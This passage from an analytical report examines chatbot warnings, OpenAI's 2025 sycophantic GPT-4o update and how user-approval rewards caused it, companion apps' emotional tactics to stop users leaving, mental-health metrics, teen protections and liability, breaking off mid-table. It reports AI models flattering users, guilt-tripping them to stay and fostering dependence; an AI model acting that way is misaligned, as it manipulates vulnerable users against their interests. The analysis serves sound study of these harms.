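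WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that states including New York and California are asking companies to remind users during conversations that chatbots are not real. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot's company, and could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which they did not test in an experiment. There seems to be no published trial of these reminders in long emotional conversations, or of prompts to take a break, so neither the states nor their critics can point to measured effects.

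### Good advice, repetition and time

A warning that makes people resist bad arguments may make them resist good ones too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked ChatGPT to stay truthful while trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

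The strongest warning made the truthful corrections 28% less effective. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw that warning also wrote more and argued back more, and their general trust in AI fell slightly. A milder note about biases that AI companies try to correct weakened the corrections less than the partisan warnings did. A politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters could use partisan warnings to make accurate information less convincing.

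The lesson by Fan and colleagues lowered the success rate of the charity's appeal as well as the success rate of the agent with no good cause. Orchinik and Rand did not test a model that was trying to correct a false belief, so their study doesn't show whether their warning would also make people resist helpful persuasion. The small change in general trust is encouraging, but people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular answer.

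It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people gave their opinion again as soon as the conversation ended. A user who reads a warning on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday. Showing it before every conversation would solve that problem, but users might stop noticing it, as people do with warnings they see often. Security researchers have found that changing a warning's appearance slows this habituation. None of the experiments with AI warnings has measured habituation, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name as a limitation of their work.

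A small field study suggests how many warnings people might face. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that used a second AI model to check every reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. It flagged 44% of replies, or about five a day per person. After a week with the flags visible, nearly all participants said they were more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change.

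The study had no control group, and the researchers paid participants a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Ordinary users would have no such reason. Many of the flags would also be debatable. In a test on 100 conversations, the checking model agreed with the researchers 75% of the time about whether a conversation had any problem, and a second human agreed with them only 71% of the time.

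The conversations that researchers have studied differ from the ones that cause most concern. Three quarters of the participants in Elangovan and colleagues' study regularly used chatbots for personal or life advice. People can become attached to an assistant over months, while the experiments that halved persuasion involved a few exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot on a subject the researchers chose. The early laboratory studies of phishing training had a similar weakness.

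### Warnings as defaults

A warning that a developer shows to everyone is a default, because users see it without having to look for it. Orchinik and Rand got their result by showing the text to every participant in the warning groups. Protection that people have to seek out reaches far fewer of them. Of the 134 people who qualified for the study by Elangovan and colleagues, only 45 installed the extension correctly and completed both weeks, although the researchers offered each of them up to $100.

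Like the email banners in the trial by Lain and colleagues, a default warning reaches users without any effort from them, but they still have to act on it. For political persuasion, the evidence is good enough to justify a short general warning. This would cost a developer almost nothing, and the developer could easily test it on real users by showing it to a random half of them and surveying both halves some weeks later. People mostly fail to act on warnings about flattery, so there a developer would have to change what the model says.

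## ChatGPT's agreeable personality and its correction

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it more flattering, and reversed the change within a week. Users didn't have to change a setting either time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some of them will not have opened it in the few days that the update was live, but one company's training mistake probably reached hundreds of millions of people, and so did the correction.

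### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

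The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

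OpenAI did not publish the weights, so this example of how such a shift works uses invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal gives 0.8 out of 1 to a candid reply to the woman who quarrelled with her brother and 0.6 to a flattering one, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

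### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally showed good results. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The only doubts came from some of the staff who try out each model by hand, who thought its behaviour felt slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

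The trial with real users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on such ratings. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over its testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so even careful users had no particular reason to be more on guard that weekend.

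OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and to let bad model behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It did not publish figures on how much more often the April version agreed with people, or on what they did as a result. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can quickly cause and remove flattery, but it does not show how much harm the flattery did.

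### Why flattery pays

The April mistake came partly from how OpenAI weighted its training signals, but the pull towards flattery comes from users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the flattering model's answers, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two models by user preference would pick the flattering one, which did more harm to users' relationships.

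OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch cases like the woman's, since she regretted her message by the weekend, but it would miss people who never find out how candid advice would have helped them and remain grateful for the support.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an even more direct incentive because they profit from time spent in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six such apps. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some acted as if the user needed permission to go.

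The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled chat experiments with 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, the most effective tactics kept them talking up to 14 times as much as an ordinary farewell did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company that treats extra minutes as a sign of satisfaction would misread its data.

Companies also have some commercial reason to avoid manipulation. People who noticed it were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. One of the six apps, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of the tactics, so developers can build such products without them. But companies see the extra minutes of use immediately, while lost customers may take months to show up in the figures. Flattery also annoys people less than guilt does, so customer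 complaints are a weaker check on it.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that so many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. It restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had become attached to a model with a reputation for pleasing them.

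For that first day, nobody using ChatGPT could switch back from GPT-5. The reversal gave subscribers that option, but not people on the free version, who may have been just as attached to GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. This figure is consistent with the research on defaults, but it understates demand because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may also have influenced the decision, though OpenAI's notice does not mention them.

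Some users found ways to keep the old personality. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people making their own replacements. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which programmers and other companies use to access OpenAI's models. This resembles the displacement that followed the blocking of Office macros, except that here the users themselves looked for another route. The people most attached to an agreeable model were probably also the most willing to do this, and outside ChatGPT they would no longer get its built-in reminders to take a break.

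The protests are evidence that people lose something when a default changes, but they don't measure how much. An office worker whose macro stops running can point to the broken spreadsheet. Someone who misses a chatbot's warmth has a real complaint too, but a person who depended on its flattery would protest as loudly as one who used it to plan short stories. No study seems to have followed GPT-4o's users to see whether they were better or worse off a few months later.

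OpenAI tried to reduce the loss by building some of the old appeal into later models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In principle, warmth and agreement are separate, since an assistant can sympathise with the woman and still suggest that she phone her brother. OpenAI could test whether they stay separate in practice by measuring how often a model endorses users' behaviour at each warmth setting, but its notice gives no such figures.

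### Users in distress

While subscribers argued about GPT-4o's tone, OpenAI was retraining GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble and how much the model's answers had improved. More than 170 clinicians helped, partly by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers.

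| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers on a hard test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers on a hard test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

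The suicide figure in the first row covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Emotional reliance means signs of attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the three numbers can't be added to get a total.

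These estimates are rough because the conversations are so rare. Suppose five in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches four of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It would flag about nine people, about five of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people who are already unwell use it too.

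### Better answers and better outcomes

The measured improvement depends heavily on who judges the answers and what they compare. On OpenAI's hard automated test for psychosis and mania, unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The estimated reduction was 65% in real use and 39% when clinicians compared answers from difficult conversations.

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, but the other two figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. This makes the gap more puzzling, because OpenAI had reported in the summer that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% cut would make the total reduction about 74%, nearly twice what the clinicians found. Different sets of conversations may explain the gap. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could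 have satisfied all of them.

The automated tests may exaggerate progress for another reason. OpenAI chose examples likely to draw bad answers. If it picked them because an earlier model had failed on them, a new model would tend to score better even if it were no safer overall, just as employees who click on one phishing email tend to do better on the next even if they have learned nothing.

All these figures measure the model's answers, not their effects on users. OpenAI counted an answer as undesired if it did not fully comply with its own guidelines, so an answer that encourages a lonely user to call a friend counts as a success whether or not the user calls. An 80% fall in undesired answers on emotional reliance therefore does not mean that 80% fewer people became dependent. Better answers probably do help some people, and it would be strange to wait for proof before teaching a model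 not to confirm a delusion.

OpenAI has studied people's wellbeing directly at least once. According to an article republished by the MIT Media Lab, the company's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and spent a month following 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. A similar study could have randomly assigned people to the August or October version of GPT-5 and compared their wellbeing a month later to test whether the retraining helped them.

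### Scores for current models

OpenAI has since moved to a more demanding test, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and tries to draw out bad answers. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives scores for four of OpenAI's Instant models.

| Instant model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
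|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Progress has been uneven. In tests with simulated users, the share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the increase was not statistically significant, and it saw no rise in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. But small differences matter in long conversations. If each reply had an independent 3.7% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one violation, compared with about 10% at the earlier rate. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, and real users are mostly less provocative than simulated ones.

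The scores also vary between publications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gave GPT-5.2 92.0% on self-harm, while the May document gives it 97.6%. OpenAI explains that it compares the latest versions of older models and that the tests vary. The 5.6-point difference between GPT-5.2's two scores is larger than the 1.1-point difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in the table, so a small change from one model to the next means little.

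OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the most recent results. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, did about as well as the models they replaced. These results can't be compared directly with the October 2025 figures, because OpenAI changed both the conversations and how it scores them.

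OpenAI does not seem to have published a new estimate of how many users show signs of distress. The Polish trade magazine Press reports that ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of emotional reliance, that would be about 1.8 million people, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the share has changed since the retraining.

Everyday flattery gets less attention in these documents than severe distress. The system cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant contain no sycophancy score, although OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test for it before each release. The company may run such tests without publishing the results, which customers have good reason to want. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises a November New York Times report on a document shared by an employee. Users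 ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems, and OpenAI's own researchers warned that the advice can inflame emotions. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their assistants can stoke tensions by giving overly categorical advice.

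### Written rules against manipulation

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out. Under the current rules, ChatGPT should help users and not flatter them, and it may adapt its tone to a person but not its facts or its honest assessment of their work. It must not pursue its own agenda through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added more explicit goals, including that the model should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to mental distress. The goal on relationships applies to the woman's quarrel with her brother, since a reply that helps her cut him off after hearing only her side does little to support the relationship.

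Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, has similar rules. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason to influence them. It may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion.

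Each company lets users and operators change some of this behaviour, but the rules still apply to everyone who keeps the default settings. Publishing a rule also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. When GPT-4o began flattering people, critics did not have to argue about whether OpenAI had intended it, because OpenAI had already classed flattery as a fault in its own document. But OpenAI did not test the model against that rule before the April 2025 launch.

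The constitution also suggests that Claude can recognise manipulation by asking whether it would be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. This test works well against a chatbot that hides a sales target or invents a reason for the user to stay. It is less useful against sycophancy like GPT-4o's, which came from how OpenAI weighted reward signals in training. A sycophantic model may have no hidden aim to disclose, so the developer has to detect flattery by measuring the model's responses.

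## Settings for teenagers and the right to opt out

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote those rules for users of all ages. AI companies have added further protections for teenagers, which differ in how much work they leave to families. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, work only after a parent and a teenager set them up. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, turns on automatically for accounts that seem to belong to someone aged 13 to 17. Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters created by other users, went furthest by removing open-ended chat for everyone under 18 in November 2025.

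### Parental controls that families have to set up

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager each need an account, and one must accept an invitation from the other, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains. The parent can then choose hours when ChatGPT won't open, change some of the teenager's settings, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk such as self-harm. Parents can't read the conversations. Teenagers can end the link whenever they like, without the parent's agreement.

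OpenAI does not seem to have published how many families have linked their accounts. Torney and Radesky asked for that number on the day of the August launch, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They were writing for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and argued that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

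The nearest figure comes from Instagram, where fewer than 10% of teenagers had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. The Post relied on unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't check the number. Fortune (2025) cites research in which fewer than half of parents made full use of parental controls. Low uptake would also fit what happened with two-step login, which hardly any business users had while it was opt-in.

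Linking a teenager's account to a parent's may protect the teenager less than parents expect. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in crisis. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the longest lasted an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer.

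In the main test, which ran for weeks, the testers received four alerts. Before the August launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. Both alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The results fit that conclusion, but a dozen accounts, some of them linked too recently, aren't enough to establish how OpenAI's system decides when to send an alert. A parent who expects an alert may mistake silence for a sign that nothing is wrong, much as some employees in a phishing trial thought a lesson page meant their company was protecting them.

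### Protections that switch on automatically

ChatGPT for Teens requires no effort from families. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company applies it to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to those its system estimates are under 18. It includes a filter for sensitive content that the teenager can't switch off. Under the rules most relevant to manipulation, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language with teenagers and should not make them emotionally dependent on it or suggest that it has feelings.

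Few teenagers opt out of Instagram's default protections, according to its owner, Meta. Instagram automatically puts teenagers into Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of American users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the restrictions. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teenagers have kept a content setting that the company introduced in four countries in October 2025.

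These figures are weak evidence of what teenagers want, because most of them can't leave on their own. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) explains that anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and has to set up parental supervision to get that permission. If 10% of them had a supervising parent, the 3% who left would be almost a third of those who could. The other figure, one in ten, is also hard to interpret, because some of those teenagers may have moved to a stricter setting that Meta launched at the same time. Neither figure includes teenagers who passed themselves off as adults.

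Staying in a protective setting helps teenagers only if the setting works. Meta asked the safety company Alice to test Instagram's Teen Accounts, and Alice found 68% less mature content than in a competitor's version for teenagers. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report from the children's campaign group Fairplay, argues that Instagram is failing to protect minors. Both can be right if the competitor also protects teenagers poorly.

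Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Child psychiatrists had judged that replies to 201 of the mental health prompts should direct the teenager to help. For accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the table shows the share of replies to those prompts that contained each kind of support.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
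|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, the three-point fall in the middle row could easily be due to chance. The other changes are harder to attribute to chance, but they aren't all in the same direction. Common Sense Media also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be the cause. Its reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds.

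The testers found almost no change in how ChatGPT handled attachment. Both before and after the launch, when one of them wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me". Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts. Torney and Radesky pointed out that teenagers can also turn up the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This may work against the rule on emotional dependence. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Dupré (2026) quotes Torney's concern that parents won't be able to tell how little has changed.

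### How age estimation works and fails

Automatic protection for teenagers depends on knowing which users are teenagers. Users can easily fake a birth date, so ChatGPT also predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account. The prediction can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months can move to the teen version. Adults placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

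The age-detection system classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would leave about 12 million without the protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, adults stuck in teen mode, but OpenAI does not seem to have published how often this happens.

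An age-prediction system estimates how likely it is that a user is under 18, and the company decides how high that likelihood must be before the protections apply. Raising the threshold applies the protections to fewer adults by mistake but usually leaves more minors without them. Suppose OpenAI set the threshold so that the system caught 88% of minors but also flagged 5% of adults. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, it would put 88 million minors and 45 million adults in teen mode, so about a third of the accounts in that mode would belong to adults.

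Common Sense Media tried to trigger the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said explicitly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched on the teen protections. The testers were only pretending to be 13, and a system that relies on long-term habits may need more than a week. Still, few parents would expect ChatGPT to keep treating a user as an adult after the user says they are 13.

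Age estimation also reduces privacy, including for adults, whom it isn't meant to protect. Adults who don't want OpenAI to infer their age from how they use ChatGPT can stop it by verifying their age, if their account offers that option, but they then have to give a selfie or ID to Persona, a company they may never have heard of. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Biometric Update criticizes OpenAI for describing the check as fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric.

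### Removing the feature

Character.AI responded to the risks of open-ended chat by removing it for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit until chat ended on 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10% of the company's 20 million users. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

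Several families had sued the company by then. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That is a serious reason to remove a feature, because a filter can catch a sexual message but can't stop a chatbot from slowly replacing a teenager's friends. But Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

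Removing a feature for one age group still depends on identifying that group. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes enforcement of the platform's age rules as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. The company announced a new age-checking system along with the ban, but there seems to be no published figure for how many teenagers get past the checks.

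Nobody seems to have measured whether the teenagers who lost access were better or worse off afterwards, or how many moved to another app. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) includes accounts from users, several of whom supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative support as well. Some had relied on companion apps to cope with hard times and wanted time to adjust. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes a similar reaction in February 2023. After a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described losing a partner.

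The evidence on whether restrictions push teenagers to other apps is just as indirect. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted 3,292 Reddit posts about romance with AI by topic. Limits on features and migration accounted for 137 posts and alternative platforms for 123, together about 8% of the total. People discuss moving when a company restricts its app, but these counts don't show how many actually move, and they weren't limited to teenagers. A teenager who moves from Character.AI to an app with no protections could end up worse off.

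### What adults, operators and developers can change

Adults can change settings without a parent's permission, but they can't change everything. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic sets the outer limits. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further if the operator allows. OpenAI's Model Spec uses a similar order of authority. The table gives examples based on Anthropic's rules.

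| Behaviour | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Tactful criticism | Users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback |
| Balance on disputed questions | Users can ask for a one-sided case, for instance to practise a debate |
| Suggestions to seek professional help | Users can stop them if there are no signs of risk |
| Claude's name and personality | Operators can give it another persona |
| Admitting to being an AI when a user sincerely asks | Operators can't switch this off |
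| Basic safety information when a life is at risk | Operators can't switch this off |
| No manipulation of users against their interests | Operators can't switch this off |

Control over romantic role-play varies by product. The company that runs a companion app usually decides whether to allow it, as Replika's did in 2023. OpenAI forbids it for teenagers in ChatGPT and has planned an "adult mode" that would let adults choose erotic conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers voted unanimously against the plan. By March 2026 the company had postponed it indefinitely but insisted that it was still coming. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that people inside the company had also warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

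### Treating adults as adults

OpenAI defends its approach by saying that it should treat adults like adults. In *Our approach to age prediction*, it promises that adults it wrongly places in the teen version will always have a quick way to restore full access. Adults can have good reasons to want less protection. A novelist writing about an abusive marriage needs a manipulative husband who sounds convincing. A student preparing for a debate needs the strongest case for one side. The woman who quarrelled with her brother may want an assistant that just listens for once. A developer that refuses all three because other users might be harmed substitutes its judgement for theirs, though it knows much less about their lives.

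Manipulation can itself lead people to opt out of protections. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a flattering model more, so flattery can make them want fewer protections against it. A companion character could even ask a lonely user to opt out, saying that the safety settings are keeping them apart. The user would then agree only because the character had exploited their loneliness.

Taken to its limit, this objection would rule out every opt-out, since a company could dismiss any choice it disliked as the result of manipulation. Many of the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back may simply have preferred it. But the objection does justify two limits. An assistant should never suggest opting out or reward a user for it, and nobody should be able to switch off the rule against manipulation itself. Users would lose little, because the assistant can write the husband's dialogue for the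 novelist and the one-sided case for the student without deceiving either of them.

### The design of an opt-out

ChatGPT decides who can leave the teen version mainly by age, which is a poor guide to how easily someone can be manipulated. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress included adults. An adult who verifies their age loses all the teen protections, even if they wanted only franker answers about violence in a novel. Separate settings would let people give up one protection and keep the others. Users can't reverse a change they don't know about, so the app should tell them when an operator has changed a protection on their behalf.

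Products vary widely in how hard they make it to opt out. ChatGPT's Study Hours let parents set times when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The feature works by adding a short tag to the teenager's message. When Common Sense Media's testers deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Quiet Hours, when the app won't open, are harder to avoid, but a teenager can get around them by changing the time zone on their device. Opting out is hardest on Instagram, which requires parental supervision.

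Microsoft's macro block is a useful model for an opt-out of moderate difficulty, because unblocking a file takes users away from the text urging them to click. An AI company could likewise put its opt-outs on a settings page outside the conversation, with a plain description of what will change. But if opting out is too hard, people may switch to an app with no protections. No published trial seems to have compared levels of difficulty for turning off AI protections, so any choice of how many steps to require is a guess.

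Opt-outs also vary in how long they last. A teenager who deletes the Study Hours tag has to delete it again in the next chat, whereas an adult who verifies their age with OpenAI is exempt from age prediction from then on. How long an opt-out lasts should probably depend on what could go wrong. A preference for harsh feedback on essays can last for years with little risk. If a company allowed users to let a companion character encourage dependence at all, it should ask them to decide again every few weeks, because they may be lonelier by then or may have stopped noticing how much time they spend with the character. Asking too often would teach people to click through the question without reading it.

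People in a crisis are the most likely to make a choice they wouldn't otherwise make. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a tester on a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. Anthropic's rule on professional help would in principle prevent something similar with adults, because users can't turn off suggestions to seek help when there are signs of risk. But that depends on the model recognising the signs, and models sometimes miss them.

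A settings page could delay requests for less protection until the next day while applying requests for more protection at once. This waiting period would not depend on recognising a crisis. It would follow the same principle as Anthropic's existing instruction that Claude be more cautious about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to be more careful. The woman could still choose an assistant that always took her side, but the change would not take effect on the evening of the quarrel.

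## Lawsuits and liability for psychological harm

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to spend on protections such as safer defaults and age checks. Liability makes them pay for the harm their products cause, which gives them the incentive Calabresi described to prevent that harm.

American judges have a formula for deciding when a precaution was worth taking. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is smaller than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

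*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year to improve how its model handles long emotional conversations, and that this would prevent 30 serious injuries, each causing $2 million in harm. The precaution costs a third of the $60 million in harm it would prevent, so skipping it would be careless. But if only one in ten of the injured people sues and wins, the developer expects to pay $6 million, so skipping the precaution is still cheaper.

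Liability therefore shifts the burden from users to developers only to the extent that claims succeed. It would do little to help the woman who quarrelled with her brother, since she is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one cold message and few courts would recognise her loss.

### Four grounds for a claim

The suits against AI companies combine several legal grounds, and the details vary from state to state.

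| Ground | What the claimant has to show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | It released an update without testing for flattery |
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous | It built a companion that pressures users to stay |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users | It knew that safeguards weakened in long conversations but kept quiet |
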